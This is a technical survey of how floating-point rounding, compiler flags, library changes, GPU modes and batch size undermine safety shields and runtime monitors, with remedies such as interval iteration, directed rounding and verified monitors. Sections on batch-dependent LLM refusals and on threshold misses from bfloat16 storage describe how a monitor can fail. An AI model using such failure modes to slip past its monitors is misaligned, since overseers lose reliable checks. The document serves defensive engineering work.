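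These rules limit the risk of each action but not of a whole run. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of causing a crash and otherwise returns the agent to a state where it could stay safe. A shield with a 5% threshold allows the action every time, and after 20 uses the chance of a crash is 64%. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shield provably enforces the threshold, but this is true only if the agent acts as safely as possible after the action. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still be very dangerous.

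Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured how large this gap can be. In a power management task, the probability of reaching a bad state was supposed to stay below 1%, but a variant of the δ-shield blocked nothing and the probability was 47.9%. A new shield that takes the agent's history into account kept it to about 1% while allowing 79% of the agent's actions. Heck and colleagues also used Storm.

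There is a proof that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the total risk and leave every safe agent alone. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has one fatal action and one harmless one, and the limit on the risk of death is 50%. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both is certain to die. The shield has no information about what the agent would do in the other room, so it must either interfere with some safe agents or let an unsafe one through.

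*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) limits the total risk by giving the agent a risk budget. If the budget is 5% and an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the agent could assign 2% to one state and 8% to the other, since the average is 5%. The budget for a state must never be less than the lowest risk achievable from there, or the agent could enter a state where no behaviour can keep to the budget. The shield therefore needs an upper bound on that risk, but value iteration gives only a lower one.

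### Stopping too soon

Value iteration traditionally stops when one more round changes the values by less than a tolerance, often 10⁻⁶. Haddad and Monmege showed in 2014 that the result can still be almost arbitrarily wrong. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues note in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) that this is true no matter how small the tolerance is.

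For example, a broken-down robot is blocking a corridor. Each second there is a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷ that someone trips over it and 6 × 10⁻⁷ that a technician removes it. Otherwise nothing changes. One of these events must eventually happen, and the probability that someone trips first is 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4. Value iteration repeatedly calculates

$$v_{k+1}=4\times10^{-7}+(1-10^{-6})\,v_k,\qquad v_0=0.$$

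The first round gives 0.0000004, a change of less than 10⁻⁶, so the program stops. A shield with a threshold of 0.1% would then allow an action that leaves the robot in the corridor, although the true risk is 40%.

Many programs instead test the relative change, which is the change divided by the current value. In this example, the relative change falls below 10⁻⁶ after about 693,000 rounds, when v is only 0.2. Getting within 10⁻⁶ of the right answer takes about 12.9 million rounds.

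A model can converge slowly even without such small probabilities. If a robot must pass 20 checks in a row, with a one-half chance of passing each, and any failure sends it back to the start, about one attempt in a million succeeds. Haddad and Monmege designed a model to converge very slowly, and Kohlen and colleagues used it as a test case.

The ten-step risks in the Pac-Man experiment do not have this problem, because ten rounds of value iteration give the exact answer apart from rounding. But a short time limit would not help in the corridor, where the risk within ten seconds is only 0.0004%.

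### Interval iteration

Interval iteration solves the stopping problem by calculating an upper bound as well. The upper bound starts at 1 instead of 0 and uses the same equation. The true probability always lies between the two bounds, so the program can stop once they are close together. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that two groups discovered this stopping rule independently, and that all model checkers had previously used rules with no guarantee. In the corridor example, the bounds develop as follows:

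| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound | Change in lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000004 | 0.9999994 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 693,000 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 million | 0.3973 | 0.4040 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 13.82 million | 0.3999996 | 0.4000006 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

At the point where the relative test stopped, the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.7, so the answer is still very uncertain. A shield that used the upper bound would be safe even then, but it would block more actions than necessary.

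The upper bound can get stuck above the true value if the agent can loop forever. Suppose a robot can either wait at the side of a road forever or cross it with a 30% risk. Its lowest achievable risk is zero. The upper bound falls from 1 to 0.3 in the first round and stays there, because waiting leads back to a state whose upper bound is 0.3. The program therefore has to find such loops and simplify the model before it starts. It can do this by checking only which states lead to which, without any arithmetic that could introduce rounding errors.

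Sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration are newer methods that also give guaranteed bounds in exact arithmetic. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider these two and interval iteration the fastest general methods, with none clearly faster than the others. TempestPy now uses sound algorithms by default, including for games in which an opponent tries to make the agent fail. Before 2026, the underlying tool had no sound algorithm for such games.

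### A probability just above one half

A sound algorithm can still give a wrong answer when it runs in floating point. Hartmanns tested this with a small model in which the highest probability of reaching a certain state is exactly 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸. The question was whether this probability is at most 1/2, so the correct answer is no. Double-precision numbers just above 1/2 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so the true value rounds to 1/2, which satisfies the bound.

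| Tool | Setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM 4.7 | Default | Yes (wrong) |
| PRISM 4.7 | Interval iteration, tolerance 10⁻¹¹ or larger | No (correct) |
| PRISM 4.7 | Interval iteration, tolerance 10⁻¹² or smaller | Yes (wrong) |
| PRISM 4.7 | Exact fractions | No (correct) |
| Storm 1.6.4 | Default | Yes (wrong) |
| Storm 1.6.4 | `--sound` | Yes (wrong) |
| Storm 1.6.4 | `--exact` | No (correct) |
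| mcsta 3.1 | Interval iteration | Yes (wrong) |
| mcsta 3.1 | Sound value iteration, optimistic value iteration or linear programming | Yes (wrong) |

With interval iteration, mcsta returned 0.5 for both bounds, so its interval did not contain the true value. PRISM's correct answers with a larger tolerance were probably luck. If PRISM returns the midpoint of its two bounds, as the standard algorithm does, stopping earlier could leave that midpoint slightly above 1/2.

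Hartmanns points out a related fault in how the tools answer yes-or-no questions. If the limit lies between the two bounds, the program should continue or report that it cannot decide, but none of the three tools appeared to check for this.

These versions date from 2021, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test on current versions of PRISM or Storm. Any version that rounds the probability to the nearest double and compares it with 1/2 will make the same mistake. In 2025, mcsta's standard interval iteration still used ordinary rounding, but Kohlen and colleagues had added a version that avoids the error. For shields built on Storm, a "sound" setting corrects the stopping rule but does not by itself rule out rounding errors.

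### When a tiny error matters

An error of 10⁻¹⁸ in a final probability has no practical effect on safety. If a billion robots each carried that much extra risk, the expected number of additional accidents would be one billionth. A designer who wants a risk below 1% can set the threshold at 0.99% and ignore errors of this size.

The same rounding error can grow when it happens in every round. Suppose that each round in the corridor example makes v too small by e. The values then settle where the yearly, or rather per-round, gain and loss balance:

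$$v=\frac{4\times10^{-7}-e}{10^{-6}}=0.4-1{,}000{,}000\,e.$$

In double precision, a rounding error of 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ per round would shift the answer by 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is harmless. In single precision, an error of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per round would shift it by 0.015, enough to affect a shield. The three model checkers use double precision for interval iteration, but slower chains magnify the error further. In a 2020 competition, mcsta ran value iteration until the numbers stopped changing altogether, but according to Hartmanns, its results were still off by more than the permitted error in 9 of the 44 problems it attempted.

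Small errors in the model's probabilities can also cause large errors in the result. Suppose a robot moves at random along a corridor, starting 1,000 steps from a drop at one end and 1,000 steps from the exit at the other. If each step is equally likely to go in either direction, the robot has a 50% chance of reaching the drop first. If the probability of a step towards the drop is 0.501 instead of 0.5, that chance rises to 98%. A designer who estimates the probabilities from data could easily be wrong by 0.001, although rounding errors in double precision are far too small to have this effect.

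Rounding can also change which events are possible in a model. If a machine fails with probability 10⁻¹⁷ at each step and otherwise keeps running, it will eventually fail with probability 1. In double precision, however, 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ rounds to 1. A program that stores only the probability of continuing and subtracts it from 1 will therefore calculate a zero probability of failure.

Comparisons with zero leave no room for a margin. Pranger and Könighofer use a threshold of zero in a game where the agent must avoid an opponent on patrol, so an upper bound of even 10⁻¹⁸ on the risk would block a safe action. The δ-shield has a similar problem when the safest action has zero risk, because it then blocks every action with any risk, for any δ above zero. In these cases, the program should identify the states with zero risk from the structure of the model.

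Errors can also spread through nested questions. A user might ask for the probability of reaching a state from which the risk of failure is at most 1/2. If rounding puts one important state on the wrong side of that threshold, the computed probability could change from 0 to 1.

### Directed rounding

Exact fractions avoid rounding but are too slow for many large models. Hartmanns's program instead rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, as in interval arithmetic, using the directed rounding modes of the floating-point standard. It does the same when it converts the model's probabilities from fractions, and it rounds the gap between the bounds up so that it doesn't stop too early.

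In the example above, the upper bound is then at least the next double after 1/2, about 0.50000000000000011. The interval contains values on both sides of the limit, so the program can report that it cannot decide. Extra digits would settle this case, but with any fixed number of digits, some differences would still be too small to resolve.

Rounding outwards can stop the bounds from getting within the tolerance of each other. On a chain where the bounds converge slowly, an iteration may improve a bound by less than the rounding takes away, so the bound stops moving. The interval still contains the correct value, but the program needs a limit on the number of iterations to guarantee that it stops.

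How much directed rounding slows a program depends on the processor. Older instructions take the rounding direction from a setting that applies to all later operations, and changing it frequently slows the program down. The newer AVX-512 instructions specify the direction for each operation. Kohlen and colleagues compared mcsta's ordinary implementation with two that use AVX-512 for directed rounding, one of them formally verified. On 49 problems, most running times were similar, and the verified version was about as fast as the other two. The ordinary version was written in C# and the other two ran as native code, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rounding on speed.

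### A proof that reaches the floating-point code

Kohlen and colleagues produced the verified version with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant similar to Rocq. They first proved that, with real numbers, the bounds from interval iteration always enclose the true probability and eventually meet. They then replaced the mathematical objects one at a time with ones an executable program can use, such as arrays in place of lists, and proved that the bounds still enclosed the true probability after each replacement. The resulting program is in LLVM, an intermediate language that compilers for C and Rust also use.

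Kohlen and colleagues' treatment of floating point is simple because it needs no estimate of the rounding error. They replace each real number in the lower bound with a floating-point number that is no larger, and each one in the upper bound with one that is no smaller. The proof then only has to show that every operation preserves this relation. Multiplication can break it for negative numbers. For example, −2 is a lower bound for 1, but (−2) × (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1 × 1. They therefore allow only nonnegative numbers, which is enough for probabilities. They also exclude zero times infinity, which would give NaN.

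The final theorem is that the program's two bounds enclose the true probability in every state. This holds however many rounds the program runs, so a mistake in the stopping test could make the interval too wide, but the interval would still contain the true probability. Interval iteration often checks the gap between the bounds only in the initial state, but covering every state matters for a shield because the agent may visit any of them.

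In every test, on models with between a million and 100 million states, the floating-point bounds agreed to within 10⁻⁶, though the theorem does not guarantee that they come close together. The verified program used about 20% more memory than the ordinary one.

Kohlen and colleagues give several reasons for this work. The published pseudocode for sound value iteration, a method designed to fix the stopping error, contains a subtle omission that affects only 1 of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection. The interval iteration routine in mcsta for expected rewards, a related calculation, fails to converge on some inputs. A paper proof can miss the first kind of error, and the second can occur even when the algorithm is correct.

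### What still has to be trusted

The trusted base includes Isabelle's kernel, the formal descriptions of LLVM and floating-point arithmetic, the compiler that turns LLVM into machine code, and the processor. It also includes the parts of mcsta that read the model and list its states, and the step that removes loops before interval iteration. Kohlen and colleagues proved that the loop removal is mathematically correct, but they had not yet verified an efficient program for it. If that step produces a model that breaks the theorem's assumptions, the guarantee does not apply.

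A short piece of unverified code also converts the model's probabilities. It turns the numerator and denominator of each fraction into doubles and divides them twice, rounding down once and up once. The numerator and denominator are 64-bit integers, and a double cannot represent every integer above 2⁵³, so the conversion itself can round, possibly in the wrong direction. Hartmanns's method assumes that both numbers convert exactly.

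An alternative is to leave the model checker unverified and check its answer. Suppose a program proposes an upper bound u that equals 1 in the bad states, and one more round of the equation does not increase u anywhere. Value iteration starts no higher than u and never rises above it, so the true risk is at most u. A checker can confirm that u meets these conditions in a single pass, rounding upwards. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require exactly this of the bounds in their shield.

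Kohlen and colleagues discuss a similar check for both bounds. Checking the lower bound is harder because it also requires evidence that the model has no troublesome loops. A shield needs only the upper bound, so it could use the simpler check on results from Storm without waiting for a verified version of Storm. The check would still not test whether the model's probabilities are correct, including any estimates of how people or other robots behave.

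## Compiler flags, library versions and hardware defaults that change results

The proof by Kohlen and colleagues assumes that the processor follows the floating-point standard, but another part of the same program can change a setting so that it doesn't. A safety program that nobody has edited can also give different answers when the compiler, maths library, graphics card or number of other users changes. Most of these differences are tiny and matter only when a result is close to a limit, and the large ones usually come from bugs.

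### A networking library that changed the arithmetic

The smallest positive number that float32 can store with full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Below that, the format has subnormal numbers, which have fewer significant digits and go down to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Arithmetic on subnormals can be slow, so Intel-compatible processors have a control register with one bit for replacing subnormal results with zero and another for treating subnormal inputs as zero.

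In 2022 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt loaded a language model package in Python and got a warning that the smallest subnormal number was zero. *Someone's Been Messing With My Subnormals!* describes how he found the cause. The program had loaded 158 shared libraries, so he loaded each one separately and repeated the check. He traced the problem to gevent, a networking library.

gevent's developers had compiled it with `-Ofast`. This sounds like a general speed setting, but it turns on `-ffast-math`, which lets the compiler depart from the floating-point standard. When GCC or Clang, the two main C compilers on Linux, built a shared library with that flag, they added a short start-up routine. The routine runs as soon as a program loads the library. It reads the control register, sets both bits and writes the register back. From then on, the whole Python process flushes subnormals to zero, including code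 whose developers never used the flag. gevent's developers had already tried to fix this by adding `-fno-fast-math`, which turned out not to cancel `-Ofast`.

Dolan-Gavitt then downloaded every version of every Python package that contained compiled code for 64-bit Intel-compatible Linux. He searched about 2.4 million shared libraries and found the routine in 5,830 of them, from 49 packages. Many were scientific packages, whose developers may have wanted fast arithmetic. Others, such as a package that stores Python objects in a database, had no obvious use for fast arithmetic and had copied their build settings from gevent. More than 2,500 packages could load the routine through their dependencies, and some of these had over a million downloads a month. He searched for one exact sequence of bytes, so he may have missed some cases.

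Flushing to zero can defeat a check that is correct under the standard:

```
if (x != y) z = 1 / (x - y);
```

With subnormals, x − y is zero only if x equals y, so testing that x ≠ y before computing z = 1/(x − y) prevents division by zero. Suppose x is 1.5 × 2⁻¹²⁶ and y is 2⁻¹²⁶ in float32. The difference is 2⁻¹²⁷, which is subnormal, and z is 2¹²⁷, which is finite. If subnormals are flushed to zero, the difference is zero and z is infinite. Flushing can also invalidate an upper bound in interval arithmetic, since a bound of 10⁻⁴⁰ becomes 0 and no longer covers the true value. Murray's machine-checked theorem about robustness certificates does not cover hardware that flushes subnormals.

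Few monitors work with numbers this small, and in double precision the flushing starts only below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. The greater worry is that a team could test a monitor thoroughly and then change its arithmetic by adding a networking package.

GCC 13 no longer adds the routine to shared libraries, after a series of patches in January 2023 called *Don't add crtfastmath.o for -shared*. A main program compiled with `-Ofast` still gets it unless the programmer adds `-mno-daz-ftz`, according to GCC's change log. Libraries compiled earlier keep the routine until someone rebuilds them. Compilers for small embedded processors may do something similar. According to the *Optimization* section of Microchip's compiler manual, a related flag may add start-up files that change the processor's floating-point settings.

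A program can check whether subnormal numbers are flushed to zero by halving the smallest normal number, and stop if the result is zero. It must do the division at run time, because a compiler may otherwise work out the answer in advance, and repeat the test whenever it loads another library.

### NaN checks that a compiler may delete

`-Ofast` also turns on `-ffinite-math-only`, as Jędrzejewski-Szmek (2023) pointed out in a mailing-list discussion of default compiler settings. This flag, which lets the compiler assume that no value is ever NaN or infinite, remained part of `-Ofast` in GCC 13.

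Under that assumption, `std::isfinite(x)` is always true, so the compiler can delete the test and the fallback that depends on it. It can also replace `!(std::abs(x) <= 0.4)` with `std::abs(x) > 0.4`. In the steering example after the Roborace crash, only the original check stopped the car when x was NaN, so this replacement removes that protection even though the programmer wrote the safe version.

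The flag affects only code compiled with it, so one remedy is to put the checks in a separate file and compile that file without the flag. Developers can then test whether the checks still work by passing a NaN through the finished program, rather than through a test build with different flags.

### A maths library with slightly different answers

The C standard sets no accuracy requirement for functions such as exp and sin. Library developers usually measure the error in units in the last place (ULPs), where one ULP is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. They regard an error of a few ULPs as acceptable.

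In 2025 the developers of R, a programming language for statistics, were preparing new tools for building R packages on Windows and planned to include version 12 of mingw-w64, which supplies part of the C library. R Project's *Sensitivity to C math library and mingw-w64 v12* explains that earlier versions had their own code for many mathematical functions. Version 12 replaced about 90 of these with the ones in Microsoft's C runtime, which is part of Windows. Microsoft's functions had not changed, but some were less accurate than mingw-w64's own.

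Twenty-one packages then failed their tests. The investigation traced 14 of the failures to the new functions, and the errors in these cases never exceeded 1 ULP. The package was at fault in 13 of the 14, and the other case was debatable. One package tested whether a result was exactly 1, which it had been for years on three operating systems, but with the new functions it was 1 + 2⁻⁵².

Another package chose between two branches by comparing a computed value with a fixed number, as a runtime monitor does. In a simplified version of the code, the result is 12.123 if sin(y) is greater than 0.543 and 157.51 otherwise. An error of 1 ULP in the sine can therefore change the result more than tenfold. The package's author had allowed for rounding when checking the final results but not in this comparison.

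The debatable case produced a NaN from code that looks safe:

```
if (x == y) z = sqrt(sin(x) - sin(y));
```

The square root of sin(x) − sin(y) should be zero when x and y are equal. The compiler already knew the value of y, so it calculated sin(y) in advance with a very accurate library. The program calculated sin(x) when it ran, using the Windows function, and got a slightly smaller answer. The difference was therefore negative, and its square root was NaN. Because x and y were equal, no test of their values could have prevented this.

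Several packages hung for a different reason. They all depended on a package with a loop that drew random numbers until the rounding function returned an integer greater than 2. The numbers were nearly always too large for that function, and its result is unspecified in that case. The old function happened to return a value that ended the loop, but the new one returned 0, so the loop kept running.

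### TF32 in PyTorch

A changed default can alter results by much more than 1 ULP. TF32 is a mode on Nvidia graphics processors, from the Ampere generation onwards, that speeds up matrix multiplication. It takes float32 inputs but uses only the first 10 of their 23 stored significand bits. The program's variables remain float32, so their type does not indicate whether the mode is on.

PyTorch 1.7 added TF32 and turned it on by default for matrix products and convolutions, the main operation in many image networks. Since version 1.12, it has been off by default for matrix products but still on for convolutions. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), last updated in June, lists the version 1.12 defaults.

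PyTorch's documentation includes a test that multiplies two random 10,240 × 10,240 matrices and compares the product with one computed in double precision. The product's entries had an average absolute value of 80.7.

| Mode | Time | Largest error | Largest error divided by average entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 (PyTorch) | 0.016 s | 0.1747 | 0.0022 |
| float32 (PyTorch) | 0.11 s | 0.0031 | 0.000039 |

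TF32 was about seven times faster, and its largest error was 56 times as big.

Users noticed TF32 rounding when they bought new graphics cards. Multiplying 1 by 1.0001 as matrices gave 1, and multiplying by the identity matrix changed the input. One user was rotating points in space, which a robot's software does constantly. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring TF32 values are about 0.0078 apart, so a position of 10.003 metres becomes 10 metres after multiplication by 1. That 3 millimetre error would matter for a filter that keeps a robot's hand a few millimetres from an obstacle.

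PyTorch's developers turned TF32 off by default for matrix multiplications, mainly so that users would know which arithmetic they were using. They left it on for convolutions because almost none of the complaints concerned them. But a float32 certificate for an image network does not cover convolutions run in TF32, so anyone relying on such a certificate has to turn TF32 off for convolutions too.

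AMD's MI300 processors always round TF32 sums down, while Nvidia's round them to the nearest value. According to PyTorch, AMD's error is two to three times Nvidia's, and it is biased downwards. If a monitor raises an alarm for high scores, a downward bias makes it miss more of them.

AMD's older MI200 processors flush subnormals to zero in 16-bit matrix operations. This affects far larger numbers than the gevent problem did, because the smallest normal number in float16 is about 0.00006. A probability of 0.00005 would become zero. By default, PyTorch avoids the flushing during the backward pass of training, where flushing can stop a model from learning, but not when the model computes its outputs.

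### Compiled and uncompiled models

PyTorch normally runs a model's operations one at a time. Its compiler, `torch.compile`, translates the whole model into faster code, combining operations and changing their order. *ProCerDCL* (2026) explains that this can change the rounding even when the compiled model is mathematically equivalent to the original. In ordinary models, rounding alone seems to have little effect on classification. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) reports that compiled and uncompiled versions consistently predicted the same labels, except in models deliberately designed to behave differently when compiled.

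Compiler bugs are a bigger problem. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 296 bug reports that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. Of these, 57 (about 19%) concerned compiled models that gave wrong outputs without an error message. Over two years, they found 116 such bugs that the developers had confirmed and explained. One of them stopped the large language model OLMo from training properly.

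The most common type, about a fifth of the 116 bugs, involved operations that overwrite their input. If two variables refer to the same memory, changing one should change the other, but the compiler sometimes treated them as separate. Other bugs came from reusing code compiled for an earlier state of the model. These bugs don't involve rounding, so the resulting errors can be any size.

Five existing testing tools together detected only 33.8% of the bugs in Li and colleagues' benchmark. Their tool, AlignGuard, uses a language model to alter existing tests so that they resemble past failures. It found 23 new bugs, 14 of which the developers marked as high priority. Zhang and colleagues compared three earlier tools and note that none checked for differences between compiled and uncompiled runs.

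Compilers may be less reliable on some companies' chips than on others. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compiled 77,291 models that had given consistent outputs on every platform without compilation. Most of the resulting discrepancies were large, which suggests compiler errors rather than rounding. Compilation reduced reliability most on Mac and Huawei hardware.

### Batch size

A server that runs a language model handles several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is and can change the answer to each request.

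*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) shows that such differences usually arise because the batch size changes, which changes how the program divides the work. Many people had blamed parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but a graphics processor that repeats the same matrix product 1,000 times returns exactly the same bits each time.

With a large batch, each core can add up one row of numbers from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the program splits a row among several cores and adds their partial sums. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) shows real code in which the batch size determines the number of splits. Suppose a row contains 2²⁴, 1, 1 and −2²⁴ in float32. The exact sum is 2, but one core adding from left to right gets 0 because it loses both ones to rounding. If two cores each take half the row, their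 partial sums are 2²⁴ and 1 − 2²⁴, and the total is 1.

Such a small difference can change the text a language model writes, because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each choice affects the next. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model was choosing between "know" and "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The model always took the likelier token, so the two answers diverged from there.

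Thinking Machines Lab gave a large model the same prompt 1,000 times with random token sampling turned off and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with two kinds of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Across the 12 combinations, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.74 in float16 and zero in float32. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was only 1.04 points. In *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

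### Refusals that depend on the batch

Safety evaluations often check whether a model refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batch conditions affect these refusals. In the first experiment, on three small models, changing the batch conditions altered 0.51% of the automatically scored results on safety prompts and 0.14% on general ability. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed answers and found a real change in behaviour in only 17. The rest were scoring errors, since the automatic scoring could, for instance, count a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, or one in 600.

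A larger experiment with 15 models did not find that safety answers were more likely to change than other answers. Depending on the model, between 0% and 2.39% of safety answers changed, and about twice as many changed from compliance to refusal as from refusal to compliance. The models whose wording changed most often with the batch also had the most changes in refusals, so a developer could use wording changes as a quick warning that refusals may change too.

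Kadadekar then reran 55 prompts that had given inconsistent results. With the standard software, 22 changed between refusal and compliance, or between a similar pair of labels. With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, none did. This is strong evidence that the order of addition caused those changes. The evidence covers only small models, and one person made the manual corrections. The rates are low, but a developer who tests a model one prompt at a time and then serves it in batches has tested a slightly different system from the one being served.

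### A score just above the threshold

Rounding can also change a verdict when the program stores a score. Suppose a monitor should raise an alarm when a score is 0.9 or more, and the network's score is 0.9002. If the program stores the score in bfloat16, it rounds it to 0.8984, the closer of the two nearest available values (the other is 0.9023). If the threshold is a float32 number, the monitor then compares 0.8984 with 0.9 and raises no alarm.

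The formats of both numbers determine where the alarm really starts:

| Format of score | Format of threshold | Lowest score that raises an alarm | Alarm at 0.9002? |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | float32 | 0.9000 | Yes |
| float16 | float32 | 0.9001 | Yes |
| bfloat16 | float32 | 0.9004 | No |
| bfloat16 | bfloat16 | 0.8965 | Yes |

Converting the score to float32 just before the comparison does not help, because the lost digits do not come back.

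The consequences depend on how many scores fall near the threshold. If a monitor screens ten million messages a day and 1% of them have scores spread evenly between 0.85 and 0.95, about 390 will fall between 0.9 and 0.9004 and pass unnoticed. These misses may not matter much, since a score of 0.9002 is hardly more alarming than 0.8999. But the stored score can also move by a whole step if the batch size changes the rounding inside the network. The same message could then raise an alarm when traffic is light and pass when it is heavy, and engineers might be unable to reproduce the miss.

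### Pinning versions

The simplest defence is to fix everything that affects the arithmetic, including the compiler and its flags, every library in the process, the graphics processor and its driver, and settings such as TF32. PyTorch does not guarantee bit-identical results between releases or even between individual code changes, so fixing only the main version number is not enough.

R's developers used this defence when they kept version 11 of mingw-w64, which gave package authors time to fix their code. R will eventually have to move to a current version, and a team that waits longer has to test more changes at once.

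A pinned system also misses security updates. Of the 79 bugs that Zhang and colleagues found in three deep learning libraries, 12 were added to CVE, the public list of security vulnerabilities. A team that froze its libraries before the fixes would keep those vulnerabilities, along with any silent errors corrected since, such as the ten compiler bugs that developers fixed after Li and colleagues reported them. Pinning also does not control batch size, which varies while the software stays the same.

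### Deterministic kernels

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor. A batch-invariant kernel adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 of its answers were identical.

The main drawback of batch-invariant kernels is that they are slower. To keep the order fixed, a kernel must divide the work the same way for every batch size. *CoRun* (2026) explains that always splitting the sums adds unnecessary work for large batches, while never splitting them leaves much of the processor idle for small ones. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) found one batch-invariant kernel to be up to seven times slower than the usual version, and notes that developers have to maintain a second set of kernels.

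Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of two widely used servers, vLLM and SGLang, took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. Many fast kernels already add numbers in a fixed order, but the server chooses among them according to the batch. Detent fixes the choice in advance and tunes it for the expected traffic. The user must supply kernels that are batch-invariant.

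Most of these kernels give the same bits only when run on the same type of graphics processor. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that also works across types, by using only operations that the floating-point standard defines exactly. Yuan and colleagues offer a partial remedy with less overhead. It stores a model's weights in 16 bits but calculates in float32, which makes differences rarer but doesn't rule them out.

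Determinism makes tests more informative, because a prompt that passed before deployment will give the same result afterwards. But the result can still be wrong. If a deterministic monitor with a threshold of 0.9 stores a message's score of 0.9002 as 0.8984, it will miss that message every time.

### Tests near the decision boundary

After an update, a team can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the decisions. Random inputs are inefficient for this because, if one decision in 600 changes, a team needs about 1,800 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing a change. By contrast, the decision changed for 40% of the prompts that Kadadekar had already found to be unstable.

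A better test set therefore contains inputs with scores just above and below the threshold, along with every input whose result has changed before. It should also include NaN, infinity and subnormal numbers. The tests should run on the compiled program at the batch sizes the server will use. Inputs far from the threshold still belong in the set, because a compiler bug can change any result.

Most of the work is in explaining the failures. R's investigator had to build 430 other packages to run the 21 that failed, and wrote a replacement maths library to identify the function responsible. Some tests had failed only because their tolerances were unrealistically small. Others were too lenient, and one package's tests passed with a result of about 600 on one platform and about 1,200 on another for the same calculation. Even a good test set can miss differences on inputs it doesn't include.

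### Margins and re-certification

A margin protects untested inputs if the error has a known limit. In the bfloat16 example, lowering the float32 threshold from 0.9 to 0.898 makes the monitor raise an alarm for a stored score of 0.8984. The monitor then catches the 390 messages it would have missed, but it also raises about 3,500 extra alarms a day for scores between 0.8965 and 0.9. Storing the score in float32 would avoid most of the extra alarms. The margin would then have to cover only the rounding inside the network, which is harder to bound. No reasonable margin covers a compiler bug or a deleted NaN check.

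The strictest policy is to recertify the system after every change. The calculation can be quick. Murray's robustness certifier takes at most 16 milliseconds per image, so 10,000 images take under three minutes. It takes longer to establish that the certifier's assumptions still hold, for instance that no library flushes subnormals to zero and no convolution uses TF32. A certificate also has to cover every batch size the server may use, since each new request can change the batch size and nobody can recertify that often.

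If that work takes weeks, a team that needs an urgent security update must choose between running software with a known weakness and running software without a valid certificate. The team will face this choice less often if it puts the final safety check in a separate process with very few libraries, because it can then update the network software at once without changing the check. A separate process would also have prevented gevent's start-up routine from affecting the check's arithmetic. The team must still recertify the check when the check's own compiler, maths library or processor changes, and passing data between processes delays every command.

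## A controller monitor verified down to machine code

A small, separate safety check is also the part of a robot's software that people have the best chance of proving correct. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) turns a proof about a robot's motion into a machine-code program, with a proof for each step in between. The final theorem is that if the sensors are right and the program has reported no violation, the robot has not hit anything.

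### The model and its proof

The example is a robot that drives down a corridor and must stop before an obstacle. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the robot's speed, V its maximum speed and ε the longest time between two runs of the controller. The controller may always stop the robot. It may choose a speed from 0 to V only if

$$d \ge \varepsilon V,$$

so that even at full speed the robot cannot reach the obstacle before the controller runs again. For the robot in the experiments, V was 25 centimetres per second and ε was 0.22 seconds, so it needed at least 5.5 centimetres to keep driving.

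Between runs, d falls at the rate v while a clock t rises from 0 to at most ε. The proof uses the inequality d ≥ v(ε − t). It holds when the clock starts, because either v is zero or d is at least εV. Both sides then fall at the same rate v, so it continues to hold. Since t never exceeds ε, the right-hand side is never negative, and so neither is d. The proof therefore covers every instant of the motion, including the time between commands. The interval check by Autenrieb and colleagues requires a separate analysis for that time.

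KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, checks the argument. The user has to supply the key inequality, but for models this simple the tool usually proves the rest automatically.

The model assumes that the robot can stop instantly. The real robot needs about 2.5 centimetres to stop from full speed, so Bohrer and colleagues built that margin into the measured distance. In effect, d is the distance to a point 2.5 centimetres short of the obstacle.

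### Monitors derived from the proof

The model allows many speeds and leaves the choice to an ordinary controller, which nobody has to verify. ModelPlex, a part of KeYmaera X, derives from the model and its proof the conditions that a program must check while this controller runs. If v⁺ is the speed that the controller proposes, the main condition of the control monitor is

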